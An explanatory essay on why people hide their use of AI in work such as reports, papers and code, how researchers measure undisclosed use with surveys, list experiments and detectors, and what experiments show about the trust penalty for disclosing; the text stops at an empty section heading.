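# Why people conceal AI involvement, and what that does to human oversight

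## AI involvement, disclosure and what human oversight needs to know

AI involvement is any part an AI system plays in making a piece of work, from correcting the grammar to doing all of it. Disclosure means telling the people who judge or rely on the work what the AI did. Concealment means denying AI involvement, or not mentioning it when those people would want to know. These terms apply to job applications, court filings, scientific papers and changes to a company's software, because in each case someone has to accept or reject work they didn't see being made.

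People can seldom tell from a work alone whether AI was involved. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, point out that readers often cannot tell AI-generated text from human writing, and that detectors (software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text) are too unreliable to settle the question. People overseeing the work therefore have to rely on what its maker tells them. Disclosure can lower the ratings that the same work receives, so makers have a reason to conceal AI use, and much of it goes unreported.

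### A scale of AI involvement

"Used AI" covers too many kinds of involvement to be a useful disclosure. For example, an engineer might write a technical report advising a city on whether to replace the pumps at a flood-control station. She would visit the station, go through the maintenance records, reach a recommendation and send the report to her head of department for approval. AI could be involved in that process at any of five levels.

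| Level | What the AI does | The pump report at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Language editing | Corrects spelling, grammar and phrasing | The engineer writes every page and a tool tidies her sentences |
| 2. Drafting or code help | Writes passages or code to a person's instructions | A model turns her notes into the background chapter and writes the script that plots pump failures |
| 3. Help with judgment | Suggests how to weigh the evidence or what to conclude | She asks a model whether repair would be enough, follows its reasoning, and writes the recommendation in her own words |
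| 4. An agent does the work under review | Plans and carries out most of the task while a person supervises | An agent, an AI system that works through many steps with software tools, gathers the records, analyses them and writes the report; she corrects and approves it |
| 5. AI does everything | Goes from request to finished work with little or no human part | She forwards the city's request to an agent and sends on the result unread |

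The top two levels follow distinctions that others have drawn for AI agents. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, rates tasks in AI research from 0 to 5. A rating of 4, "leads", means that the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. A rating of 5 means little or no human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential. An "observer" can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers may stop paying attention and rubber-stamp whatever arrives, which would effectively turn level 4 into level 5. Work at these levels is already common in some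 places. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI led 26% of the AI research and development work at the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The order of the lower levels is more open to dispute. Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating*, propose a public label that also runs from 0 to 5, with brainstorming with a model at 2 and having a model lightly edit a paragraph at 3. An engineer who took her reasoning from a model but wrote every word herself would therefore rate lower than one who had it smooth her prose. That order makes sense for a label meant to tell readers how much of a text came from a machine. The reverse order is more useful to a reviewer, because the wording doesn't reveal whether the judgment was borrowed. Xexéo (2026), in *A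 Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, also observes that AI may still have shaped the structure of an argument after a human has rewritten every sentence.

Xexéo doubts that any single scale will do. He separates how far AI edited a text, how the text came into being, how anyone reviewed it, why the author used AI, who controlled the process and whether a record of it survives. Review matters most here, because the level of AI involvement may not show how carefully anyone checked the text. A level 4 report that the engineer checked line by line may be safer than a level 2 report containing a script she never ran. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) combines level and review, defining high human involvement as the author supplying most of the contribution and closely verifying what the AI produced. It is better for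 a reviewer to ask about the two separately.

Xexéo concedes, though, that adding categories has drawbacks, because people tire of filling them in, disagree about neighbouring levels and end up with false precision. A version of this problem seems to have arisen in drafting the European Union's voluntary code on labelling AI content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) announced a simplified text that completely removed the taxonomy separating AI-generated from AI-assisted content.

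### Silence, vague answers and false answers

Suppose the engineer's department has no rule about AI, its submission form has no question about it, and she says nothing. Whether that counts as concealment depends on whether her readers would want to know, and at level 1 they mostly would not. STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) lists nine uses of AI in manuscripts and notes that disclosure of the first, language refinement, is unnecessary under the association's 2023 guidelines. The law rarely requires disclosure either. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires clear labels from 2 August 2026 on deepfakes and certain published texts on matters of public interest, which would not include an internal report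 about pumps.

Silence can still be honest at higher levels of the scale, because the people who produce work and the people who read it disagree about what needs to be disclosed. Fang and colleagues gave 727 people hypothetical reading and writing situations and asked whether disclosure was necessary in each. People in the reader's position were more likely to say yes. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers became more likely to want disclosure and writers became less likely to. The study measured opinions, not conduct, but it suggests that an engineer at level 4 may sincerely see nothing to report when her head of department would most want to know.

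A vague disclosure is harder to notice than a missing one because the form has been filled in. Xexéo's example is the sentence "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript", which he calls "often true but weak". It leaves open whether AI checked the grammar or shaped the argument, and whether the author reviewed the output. The engineer could sign it at either level 1 or level 5. Some people will choose such a sentence because it satisfies the rule with little downside for them, and others because nobody has given them better wording.

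False answers include flat denials and understatements, such as "only for grammar" about a report that an agent wrote. A person can also give a false account without answering any question, by presenting the work as something it is not. Xexéo cites a March 2026 policy of Brazil's national research council, CNPq, which permits generative AI and requires researchers to declare the tool and its purpose, but forbids them to submit AI-produced content as if a human had written it. A more serious case is the last of the STM Association's nine uses, presenting AI output as original research data, which the association's 2023 guidelines recommend prohibiting. In the pump report, an example would be a table of vibration readings that nobody took.

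People who have innocently left out AI involvement will often disclose it when asked directly. If an answer is vague, a more specific question will make it clearer, though either kind of question helps little when someone is prepared to lie.

### What oversight needs to know

Human oversight means that a person can notice a fault and do something about it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four necessary conditions: the power to change the outcome, "epistemic access", self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) spells out as knowledge of the system, its state, the available interventions and their consequences. The head of department can reject the pump report, is attentive and means well. If he does not know that an agent wrote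 it, he lacks only the knowledge, but on this account that can be enough to make his oversight ineffective. The 2024 paper allows that how much he needs to know varies with the context, so an undisclosed spell-checker does no harm.

The EU AI Act's human oversight duty for high-risk AI systems is little help to a reader who does not know that anyone used one. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists this duty among the obligations whose starting dates the Commission proposed to move. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the dates since adopted for high-risk systems as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

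What the head of department needs to know falls under three headings: provenance, accountability and human-in-the-loop review.

**Provenance** is the record of where a piece of work came from and how people or machines made it. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which can be used to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For work that humans and AI made together, *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) proposes that the record state who exercised final judgment, who bore liability and which stages were synthetic. Without this record, a reviewer can misjudge which parts to check and how much to trust them. Suppose a head of department believes an engineer described the pumps from her own visit,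 so he skims that chapter and spends his hour on the cost estimates. If a model composed the description from old records, he has trusted the part that most needed checking. He may also mistake a second consultant's matching report for independent confirmation, when the same model drafted both.

**Accountability** means that an identifiable person can explain the work and must answer for its faults. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A name on the cover identifies the person but doesn't show that they can explain the work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague must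 approve. The survey asked which two things they most wanted to see up front. Similar shares chose a named maintenance owner for human-authored and AI-authored changes (13.8% and 12.6%), but the share choosing an explicit statement that the submitter could explain and maintain the change rose from 16.3% for human authors to 33.9% for AI. People ordinarily assume that an author can explain the work, but when the author is AI they want someone to vouch for it. If they don't know AI was involved, they may accept a signature without asking whether the signer can explain the work. The head of department takes the engineer's name to mean that she can defend the recommendation, and learns that she can't only when a pump fails and he has to ask her why the report discounted earlier breakdowns.

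**Human-in-the-loop review** requires a person to examine work before it takes effect. Here the mistaken decision is to release the report. The department may count on two careful readings, one by the engineer as she writes and one by her superior before he approves it. At level 5 her superior is the first human to read the report, but he approves it believing that she has already read it. Even a full provenance record might not correct him. Rahman and colleagues stress that a record of how someone produced a change does not establish that anyone checked it against the project's requirements. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), on AI-produced research results, describes a related gap in automated checks, which certify the artefact checked but not its author's claim about it. The paper concludes that the human's share of the work must be recorded.

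*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) raises a more radical objection to relying on review. It argues that to spot an error, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or be able to derive it, in which case the AI's contribution was redundant. If that held generally, disclosure could not make review effective. But it seems too strong, because looking up a cited maintenance record or rerunning a calculation takes far less effort than writing the report did. The objection is more convincing at level 3, where the AI contributed a judgment and no easy test exists, so reviewers have another reason to want to know the level.

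### The maker, the judge and the checker

Every review involves someone who did the work, someone who checks whether it is sound enough to act on, and someone who decides whether to hire, promote, pass or punish the person who did it. The same person or institution often does both the checking and the deciding. For example, a head of department may approve an engineer's report on a pump in March and write the engineer's appraisal in December. A court examines the law cited in a brief and can also sanction the lawyer who filed it.

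Even people whose only job is to check a piece of work tend to consider who made it, and knowing about the maker does help them check. Rahman and colleagues summarise earlier research in which a contributor's history and standing in a project were associated with the acceptance of their pull requests, and describe how reviewers use a track record to decide how much evidence to ask for. But checkers also use what they learn about the work to judge its maker. "A model wrote the failure analysis and I have not tested it on the older pumps" may be the most useful sentence a checker could receive, but it also sounds like an admission when he is judging the engineer. The checker and everyone who lives behind the flood barrier benefit from the disclosure, while the engineer bears any consequences.

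Cover letters and school applications are meant to help readers evaluate the writer. Fang and colleagues expected people's views on disclosure to differ between such texts and those meant to teach or entertain, but they found no overall effect of purpose.

### How an experiment isolates a label

Finding out whether disclosure harms the maker requires experiments, because in ordinary records the people who disclose may also have used more AI, or handed in weaker work, than those who don't. Either difference would lower their ratings even if disclosure had no effect.

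Researchers avoid this problem by holding the work fixed. They make two copies of one report, identical except that one includes a line saying the author used AI. They randomly assign raters to the copies, so that harsh and generous raters are spread evenly apart from chance, and ask everyone the same questions. Any difference in average ratings beyond what chance would produce must then come from the line. If the line lowers ratings, the drop is the disclosure penalty. Adding a third group, who learn from someone else that the author used AI and kept quiet about it, would let researchers measure the exposure penalty, which is the drop in ratings when another person reveals the use.

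Disclosing AI involvement can change how people check a text as well as how they judge it. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared how people edited AI-written and human-written abstracts with the source disclosed or undisclosed. Among editors with a master's degree or higher, disclosing that an abstract came from AI was associated with a 16.1-point drop in restructuring and an 18.8-point rise in substitution. Editors with less education treated AI-written and human-written abstracts much alike.

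As Rahman and colleagues note, the design isolates the response to information about the source in one task, whereas a working reviewer may also know the author and who will maintain the result. Raters who see no label may suspect AI anyway, which would make the measured penalty smaller than it would be if they firmly believed the unlabeled work was human.

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often convert the difference into an effect size called *d*:

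*d* = (average rating without the label − average rating with the label) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average, and researchers usually pool it across the two groups. If unlabelled copies average 5.2 out of 7, labelled copies average 4.8 and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.4. Some researchers subtract the other way round and report a penalty as a negative number. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *d* measures the size of a difference but not how sure we can be that the difference is real, which depends heavily on the number of raters.

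With a *d* of 0.4, labelled and unlabelled ratings still overlap a great deal. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen unlabelled rating is higher than a randomly chosen labelled one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The same shift hurts labelled submissions more when selection is strict. If only 10% of unlabelled submissions pass, fewer than 5% of labelled ones would.

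## Measuring how much AI use goes unreported

Unreported AI use is the gap between how much AI people use and how much they disclose. Disclosures are fairly easy to count because they appear in forms and acknowledgements, but use is harder to estimate. Researchers have asked people about their own use and their peers' use, asked how many items on a list apply to them so that their answer about AI stays hidden, and run AI detectors on finished work. The results differ so much that a figure for hidden AI use means little unless readers know how it was measured.

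### Asking people directly

The largest direct survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only the 32,352 who had jobs received the questions about AI at work. Of the employees who answered, 57% admitted to using AI in non-transparent ways, such as avoiding revealing that they had used it or presenting AI-generated content as their own. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page still lists this edition as the one to cite, so the best-known figure on hidden AI use at work is now almost two years old.

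The 57% figure is also broad, because it appears to include everyone who chose anything other than "never" on a scale from "never" to "very often". Only about four in ten said they did either of these things "sometimes" or more often. The figure also doesn't distinguish someone who once didn't mention that AI had tidied up an email from someone who regularly passes off an agent's reports as their own.

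On the other hand, people may have under-reported what they do. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues warn of social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, call it a pervasive threat to survey research. Anonymity probably reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a small pilot study, about a third of the students who had generated code with AI admitted to AI plagiarism in an anonymous survey. When the researchers invited 15 students to an interview on the subject, only one accepted.

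Survey estimates of hidden AI use can depend as much on wording and sampling as on respondents' honesty. TechRadar's *Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide their use from their employers, about half the Melbourne figure. Estimates of rule-breaking vary even more. According to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), almost one in ten of 25,000 UK workers had used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools. Rule-breaking also differs from non-disclosure, since people can hide their use of a tool their employer allows.

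People may understate their AI use where it is embarrassing, but some employers now reward it, so direct answers can also overstate it. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas says that workers whose employers encourage AI may claim to use it more than they do. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them. A manager who has urged staff to use AI should not assume that they are understating their use.

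### Asking about other people

Indirect questioning asks people what others do, because people who won't admit to something themselves may still say that others do it. *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) applied this method to 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, while about 90% said the average student did. The two figures should roughly match, according to the University of Chicago's account of the study, because the respondents belong to the population they are describing.

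The 30-point gap has two possible sources, which add up:

peer figure − self-reported figure = (true share − self-reported figure) + (peer figure − true share)

The first bracket is under-reporting and the second is overestimation of other people's use. If 90% of the students really use AI, the whole gap is under-reporting. If 60% do, the students reported their own use honestly and the whole gap is overestimation. If 75% do, each accounts for half. The survey results don't show which case is true, because the survey measured only the two figures on the left.

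Ling, Kale and Imas asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, respondents said that admitting to AI use meant admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do the coursework independently, and one suggested that students feared expulsion. The researchers concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause of the gap. Imas estimates that the true share is close to 90%, though he acknowledges that he has no record of what the students actually did. But these 98 students were explaining other people's answers, and anyone who already believed that nearly everyone uses AI would naturally take the 60% figure as a sign of lying. At least one respondent instead thought that a small group of heavy users had given the rest a false impression of how common AI use was.

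*Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) provides separate evidence that students hide their AI use. The 19 computing students interviewed overwhelmingly said they concealed it from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. This makes some under-reporting likely, but we can't estimate how much from 19 interviews. It also complicates the peer question, because students who hide their use from each other have less evidence for guessing what their classmates do.

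The wording may also have produced part of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the 90% figure is the share of respondents who believed that the average student uses AI. If 60% of students used AI, the average student would be a user, so honest and fully informed respondents would all say yes, and the peer figure would be 100%. Asking "Out of 100 students here, how many use AI?" would avoid this problem. The study's question about frequency is less vulnerable. According to Imas, the median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for oneself was zero to one. Those are different kinds of average, but the distance between them suggests that wording doesn't explain the whole gap.

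Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among employees, 47% said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. Among students, the figures were 56% and 84%. The same caution applies here, because a whole office can notice one careless colleague. The share of people who have seen or heard of inappropriate use is therefore not an estimate of the share who do it.

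### Hiding the answer in a list

A list experiment lets people admit to something without anyone, including the researchers, learning who did. The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to each group's average, so the difference between the averages estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

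Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. The harmless statements were about things like top marks and plans for summer courses, and the sensitive one was about having used ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests. Students who saw only the harmless statements agreed with 1.821 of them on average, while those who also saw the sensitive one agreed with 2.058 statements. The difference of 0.237 implies that 23.7% had cheated. When Nguyen and Goto then directly asked the students who had seen the shorter list, 9.6% said they had. The list estimate is about two and a half times the direct one, though the paper describes it as almost three times.

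These students had good reason to deny it. Their schools, which also distributed the survey, regularly reminded them that a first offence meant failing the subject and a repeat meant expulsion. A third group received a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future, and the gap disappeared, with the list giving 21.6% and the direct question 22.5%. Students apparently minded admitting to a past offence more than admitting to planning one. The result also supports the method, because it shows that a list doesn't automatically produce a higher number than a direct question.

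The main drawback is noise, because each answer also includes several harmless items that vary from person to person. The standard error on the 23.7% is 6.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 37%. The direct question has a standard error of only about 1.4 points, and matching that with a list would take more than 20,000 students. Small subgroups can give impossible results. Nguyen and Goto's figures put cheating at 30.1% among newly enrolled men and 40.1 points lower among newly enrolled women, which implies a rate of about minus 10% for the women.

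The method also fails to hide the sensitive answer when every statement is true of someone, because that person would have to report the maximum. Nguyen and Goto tried to prevent this by including one harmless statement that most students would accept and another that most would reject. Even a well-designed list mainly hides answers from other people. Imas says that related techniques, which hide answers behind a randomising device, work less well when people don't want to admit something to themselves, and the same is probably true of lists. The Vietnamese result is good evidence that direct questions can miss a lot of AI use where punishment is severe, but it comes from one university in 2023 and doesn't justify multiplying other surveys' figures by two and a half.

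### Correcting a detector's errors

Detectors don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they make two kinds of mistake. The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that a detector correctly flags, so a low rate means that it misses a lot. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags as AI-made. The flagged share of a pile of submissions therefore combines correct and false alarms:

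flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 30% of submissions. The share that involved AI is then (0.30 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 33%. Out of 1,000 submissions, about 326 would involve AI. The detector would catch 293 of those and wrongly flag about 7 of the other 674, for a total of 300, which matches the 30% flagged. If 5% of authors disclosed AI use, and all of them did use it, then about 28% of submissions involved undisclosed AI.

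The estimate depends on the accuracy of both rates. If the false positive rate were 10%, the same 30% of papers flagged would imply a true share of 25%. If the false positive rate were 1% but the detector caught only 60% of AI text, the true share would be 49%. A vendor's published rates may not hold for another field, a newer model or text revised by hand. An editor can measure the false positive rate by running the detector on papers the journal received before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since nearly all of them would have been written without such tools. Measuring the detection rate requires AI-written samples that resemble real submissions, including some edited by a person.

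The formula also doesn't specify what kind of AI involvement the detector picks up. A text detector might well flag sentences polished by AI, which is level 1 on the scale of AI involvement, and miss a conclusion borrowed from AI, which is level 3.

### Forty papers for every disclosure

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in PNAS in February 2026, compared estimated AI use in journal papers with the use they disclosed. The study covered 5.2 million papers from 5,114 leading journals. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies.

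To estimate that use, they adopted a method that *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had applied to 1.1 million papers. AI models use certain words more often than people do, so those words become more common across a field as its share of AI text grows. If an adjective occurs in 1% of human-written abstracts, 11% of AI-written ones and 3% of the abstracts being studied, the correction formula gives (3 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1), or 20% AI-written. The actual method uses all the adjectives at once and finds the mixture of human and AI writing that best fits the observed frequencies. It estimates the AI-written share of the whole group but can't show whether any single paper was AI-written.

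He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that acknowledged AI help with the writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. AI use in that quarter, estimated from statistical signs, was about 40 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 17%.

A gap that large is probably real, but both figures behind the ratio are uncertain. The 17% is a share of pooled text, so it could reflect a few papers that AI wrote entirely or many papers that each contain a little AI writing. In the second case, more authors would have used AI and the ratio would be higher. He and Bu also acknowledge that formulaic technical prose and the habits of non-native English speakers can look like AI writing, which would make the true ratio lower. They counted disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections. Some journals collect disclosures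 through the submission system or in a cover letter, so authors who told their editor may have been counted as not disclosing.

A bigger problem is that many authors who disclosed no AI use may not have been required to. Publishers often exempt the lightest uses, and the method can't distinguish polishing from drafting. In The Scientist, Bradford quotes Glynn, a critic of the study, who objects to exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. The 40 to 1 ratio therefore measures undisclosed use, of which an unknown part is concealment.

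More recent evidence from machine learning suggests that disclosure depends heavily on whether anyone asks. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) notes that 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading conference in the field, included a statement on AI use. For 2027, the conference made a section on AI use compulsory. Leysen and colleagues read a random sample of 160 submissions from that year, and none reported using no AI. In 24 of them, the authors said that AI had done research work largely on its own. Machine-learning researchers probably use AI more and feel less embarrassed about it than most authors in He and Bu's journals, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, disclosure rose from 64% to everyone in the sample within one year in one field, so it seems unlikely that most of the missing statements in 2026 came from authors determined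 to hide something. Even with a compulsory section, authors can understate what the AI did.

### Choosing and combining methods

The choice of method depends mostly on how many people there are to ask, what they stand to lose, and whether their work produces text to examine.

| Setting | Start with | Combine it with | What the second method adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference | Corrected detector share, set against disclosures | Anonymous survey of the same authors | AI help with ideas and judgment, which leaves no trace in the wording |
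| Large university with strict penalties | List experiment | Direct question to the group that saw the shorter list | An estimate of how much students hold back |
| Single class or small team | Anonymous direct question | Peer question that asks for a number out of 100 | A sign of which way the answers may lean |
| Employer | Anonymous direct question | Records of AI traffic on company systems | Evidence that doesn't depend on what staff choose to say |

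Imas lacked a record of actual behaviour, and traffic records come closest to providing one. Claims Journal reports that the security firm Cyberhaven, which tracks data movements at hundreds of companies, found a third of employees using AI through personal accounts. Traffic records also miss a good deal. An employment lawyer quoted in the same article points out that employers may have no evidence of what staff do with ChatGPT on their own phones. Monitoring may also make people less willing to answer a survey honestly, so it makes sense to run the survey first.

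He and Bu checked their estimates against a list of typical AI words and against a count of words that had become unexpectedly common. Both followed the main results closely over time (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98). But all three methods rely on vocabulary, so a change in how people write could bias all three, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the error. The correlations also show only that the estimates follow the same trend, not that their level is right. An anonymous survey of authors would have been a more independent check, because its errors come from memory and embarrassment.

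Disagreement between two methods can also help locate the problem. In the journal where the corrected detector share is 33%, only 5% of authors disclose AI use. If about 30% of the journal's authors report it in an anonymous survey, they know they used AI and will say so when it is safe, so the editor should look at the disclosure form and what happens to people who fill it in. If only 8% report it, the authors may be hiding it even in an anonymous survey, or may not think of language polishing as AI use. The detector may also be wrong, which the editor can test by running it on papers from before 2022.

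## Testing whether disclosure costs the person who discloses

Authors who admit to AI use in an anonymous survey may have good reason to leave it off a journal's form. In most experiments that keep the work the same and vary only what raters learn about AI use, raters think less of the person when they learn that AI was used. This disclosure penalty ranges from too small to detect to so large that the two sets of ratings barely overlap. Much of the variation seems to depend on who is judging and what the work is supposed to show about the person who made it.

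### Disclosure and trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust in people, such as supervisors, professors, analysts and artists, and in organisations, such as investment funds. Disclosure consistently lowered trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

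Readers can't compare these percentages directly with the *d* values that other studies report, because the percentages depend on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 7, a fall from 5 to 4 is 20%. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 6, that fall would be from 4 to 3, or 25%.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to a loss of legitimacy, which is the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, a summary they wrote for EGADE Business School, they argue that people expect human skill and effort in work of this kind. Someone who discloses AI use reveals a departure from that expectation, which the audience would otherwise assume had been met.

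The loss of trust after disclosure went beyond any distrust of what AI produces. According to Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust a human who discloses AI use less than they trust an AI agent doing the same task alone. If the output were the main worry, people should trust the agent less. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that it is less clear who did what when a human and an AI work together.

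Better models would reduce the penalty if it came from distrust of the output, but if it came from doubts about the legitimacy of using AI, it would shrink only as people came to accept AI in that kind of work. Both causes probably contribute, because evaluators who thought AI was accurate and those who viewed technology favourably imposed a smaller penalty, but still imposed one.

Ober reports that trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether people disclosed voluntarily or because a rule required it, though a compulsory statement might seem to show only that the author followed the rule. However, these experiments basically compared people who disclosed with people who didn't. If everyone has to disclose, and does, nobody gains by staying silent, although authors who relied heavily on AI may still lose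 out to those who used it lightly.

Mild disclosures may fail partly because people don't believe them. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants punished peers at their own expense for having used a language model, and they punished heavier use more. But they were harsher on people who said their use was low than on people whose low use they could observe. An audience like that may suspect that someone who says "only for proofreading" used the model for more.

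### When someone else reveals the AI use

People who stay silent about using AI risk an exposure penalty. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the person disclosed it. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article republished by the University of Arizona, they suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy.

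Whether it is depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure costs a person *D* in lost trust, exposure costs *E*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, then silence has an expected cost of *p* × *E*. Disclosure is the cheaper choice only when

*p* > *D* ÷ *E*

Suppose people lose one and a half times as much trust when they are exposed as when they disclose. Someone who cared only about keeping other people's trust would then do better to disclose if the chance of exposure were above two-thirds. If exposure lost them three times as much trust, the threshold would be one-third. Formal punishment, such as dismissal or a retracted paper, raises *E* and lowers the threshold further. But most people who don't mention using AI for a report or an email probably face a chance of exposure well below either figure, so the exposure penalty on its own is a weak reason for them to disclose.

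### Readers who hear nothing about AI

Readers don't seem to look for AI, either. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex: a thank-you from a close friend, an application to work as a nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst's job, or feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four, and the researchers lightly edited them. They told some participants that Alex had written the email word by word, some that Alex had generated all of it with AI and changed nothing, and some that it could be either. The rest heard nothing about AI before they gave their ratings.

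Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings, so that zero is about average, and combined them.

| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote the email | +0.39 |
| It could be either | +0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The difference between the second and last rows is very large (*d* = 1.69). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the human writer is higher than a random rating of the AI user about 88% of the time. The first two rows don't differ significantly (*d* = 0.07). Readers who were told nothing gave Alex full credit for writing the email, even though 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message of their own in the previous two weeks. For someone deciding whether to disclose, the relevant comparison is with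 silence, which in this experiment worked as well as a believable claim to have written every word.

Mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the ratings, but not by much. Zhu and Molnar treat an unsure reader's impression as a weighted average of the other two:

impression when unsure = (1 − *q*) × impression of a human writer + *q* × impression of an AI user

Here *q* is the probability the reader assigns to AI having written the message. The averages in the table give *q* = (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94), or about one in five. Readers may have been more suspicious than that. Wrongly accusing someone can seem worse than being fooled, so some may have given Alex the benefit of the doubt.

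By the same equation, the penalty could shrink even if no one thought better of AI. The penalty for disclosing rather than staying silent is (1 − *q*) times the full gap between how readers judge a human writer and an AI user. If readers came to believe that AI had written half of all unlabelled messages, the penalty would fall to half the gap, but readers would also discount messages that people had written themselves. The equation may be too simple, though. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust regardless of whether the AI involvement was already known, perhaps because a disclosure draws attention to it.

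Using AI often doesn't seem to make people more likely to suspect that others are using it. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar describes this experiment and a second one, which together had more than 1,300 participants. When nobody told participants who had written the message, those who used AI at least every other day assumed a human had, just as those who rarely or never used it did. The frequent users penalised disclosed AI use slightly less.

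The *d* of 1.69 is probably near the top of the range, because Alex's AI use was at level 5 on the scale of AI involvement and a thank-you or a job application is supposed to reveal something about its writer. The background chapter of a pump report, which an engineer might have a model draft, doesn't serve that purpose. However, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI had created and for messages it had only helped with.

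### Competence, laziness and hiring

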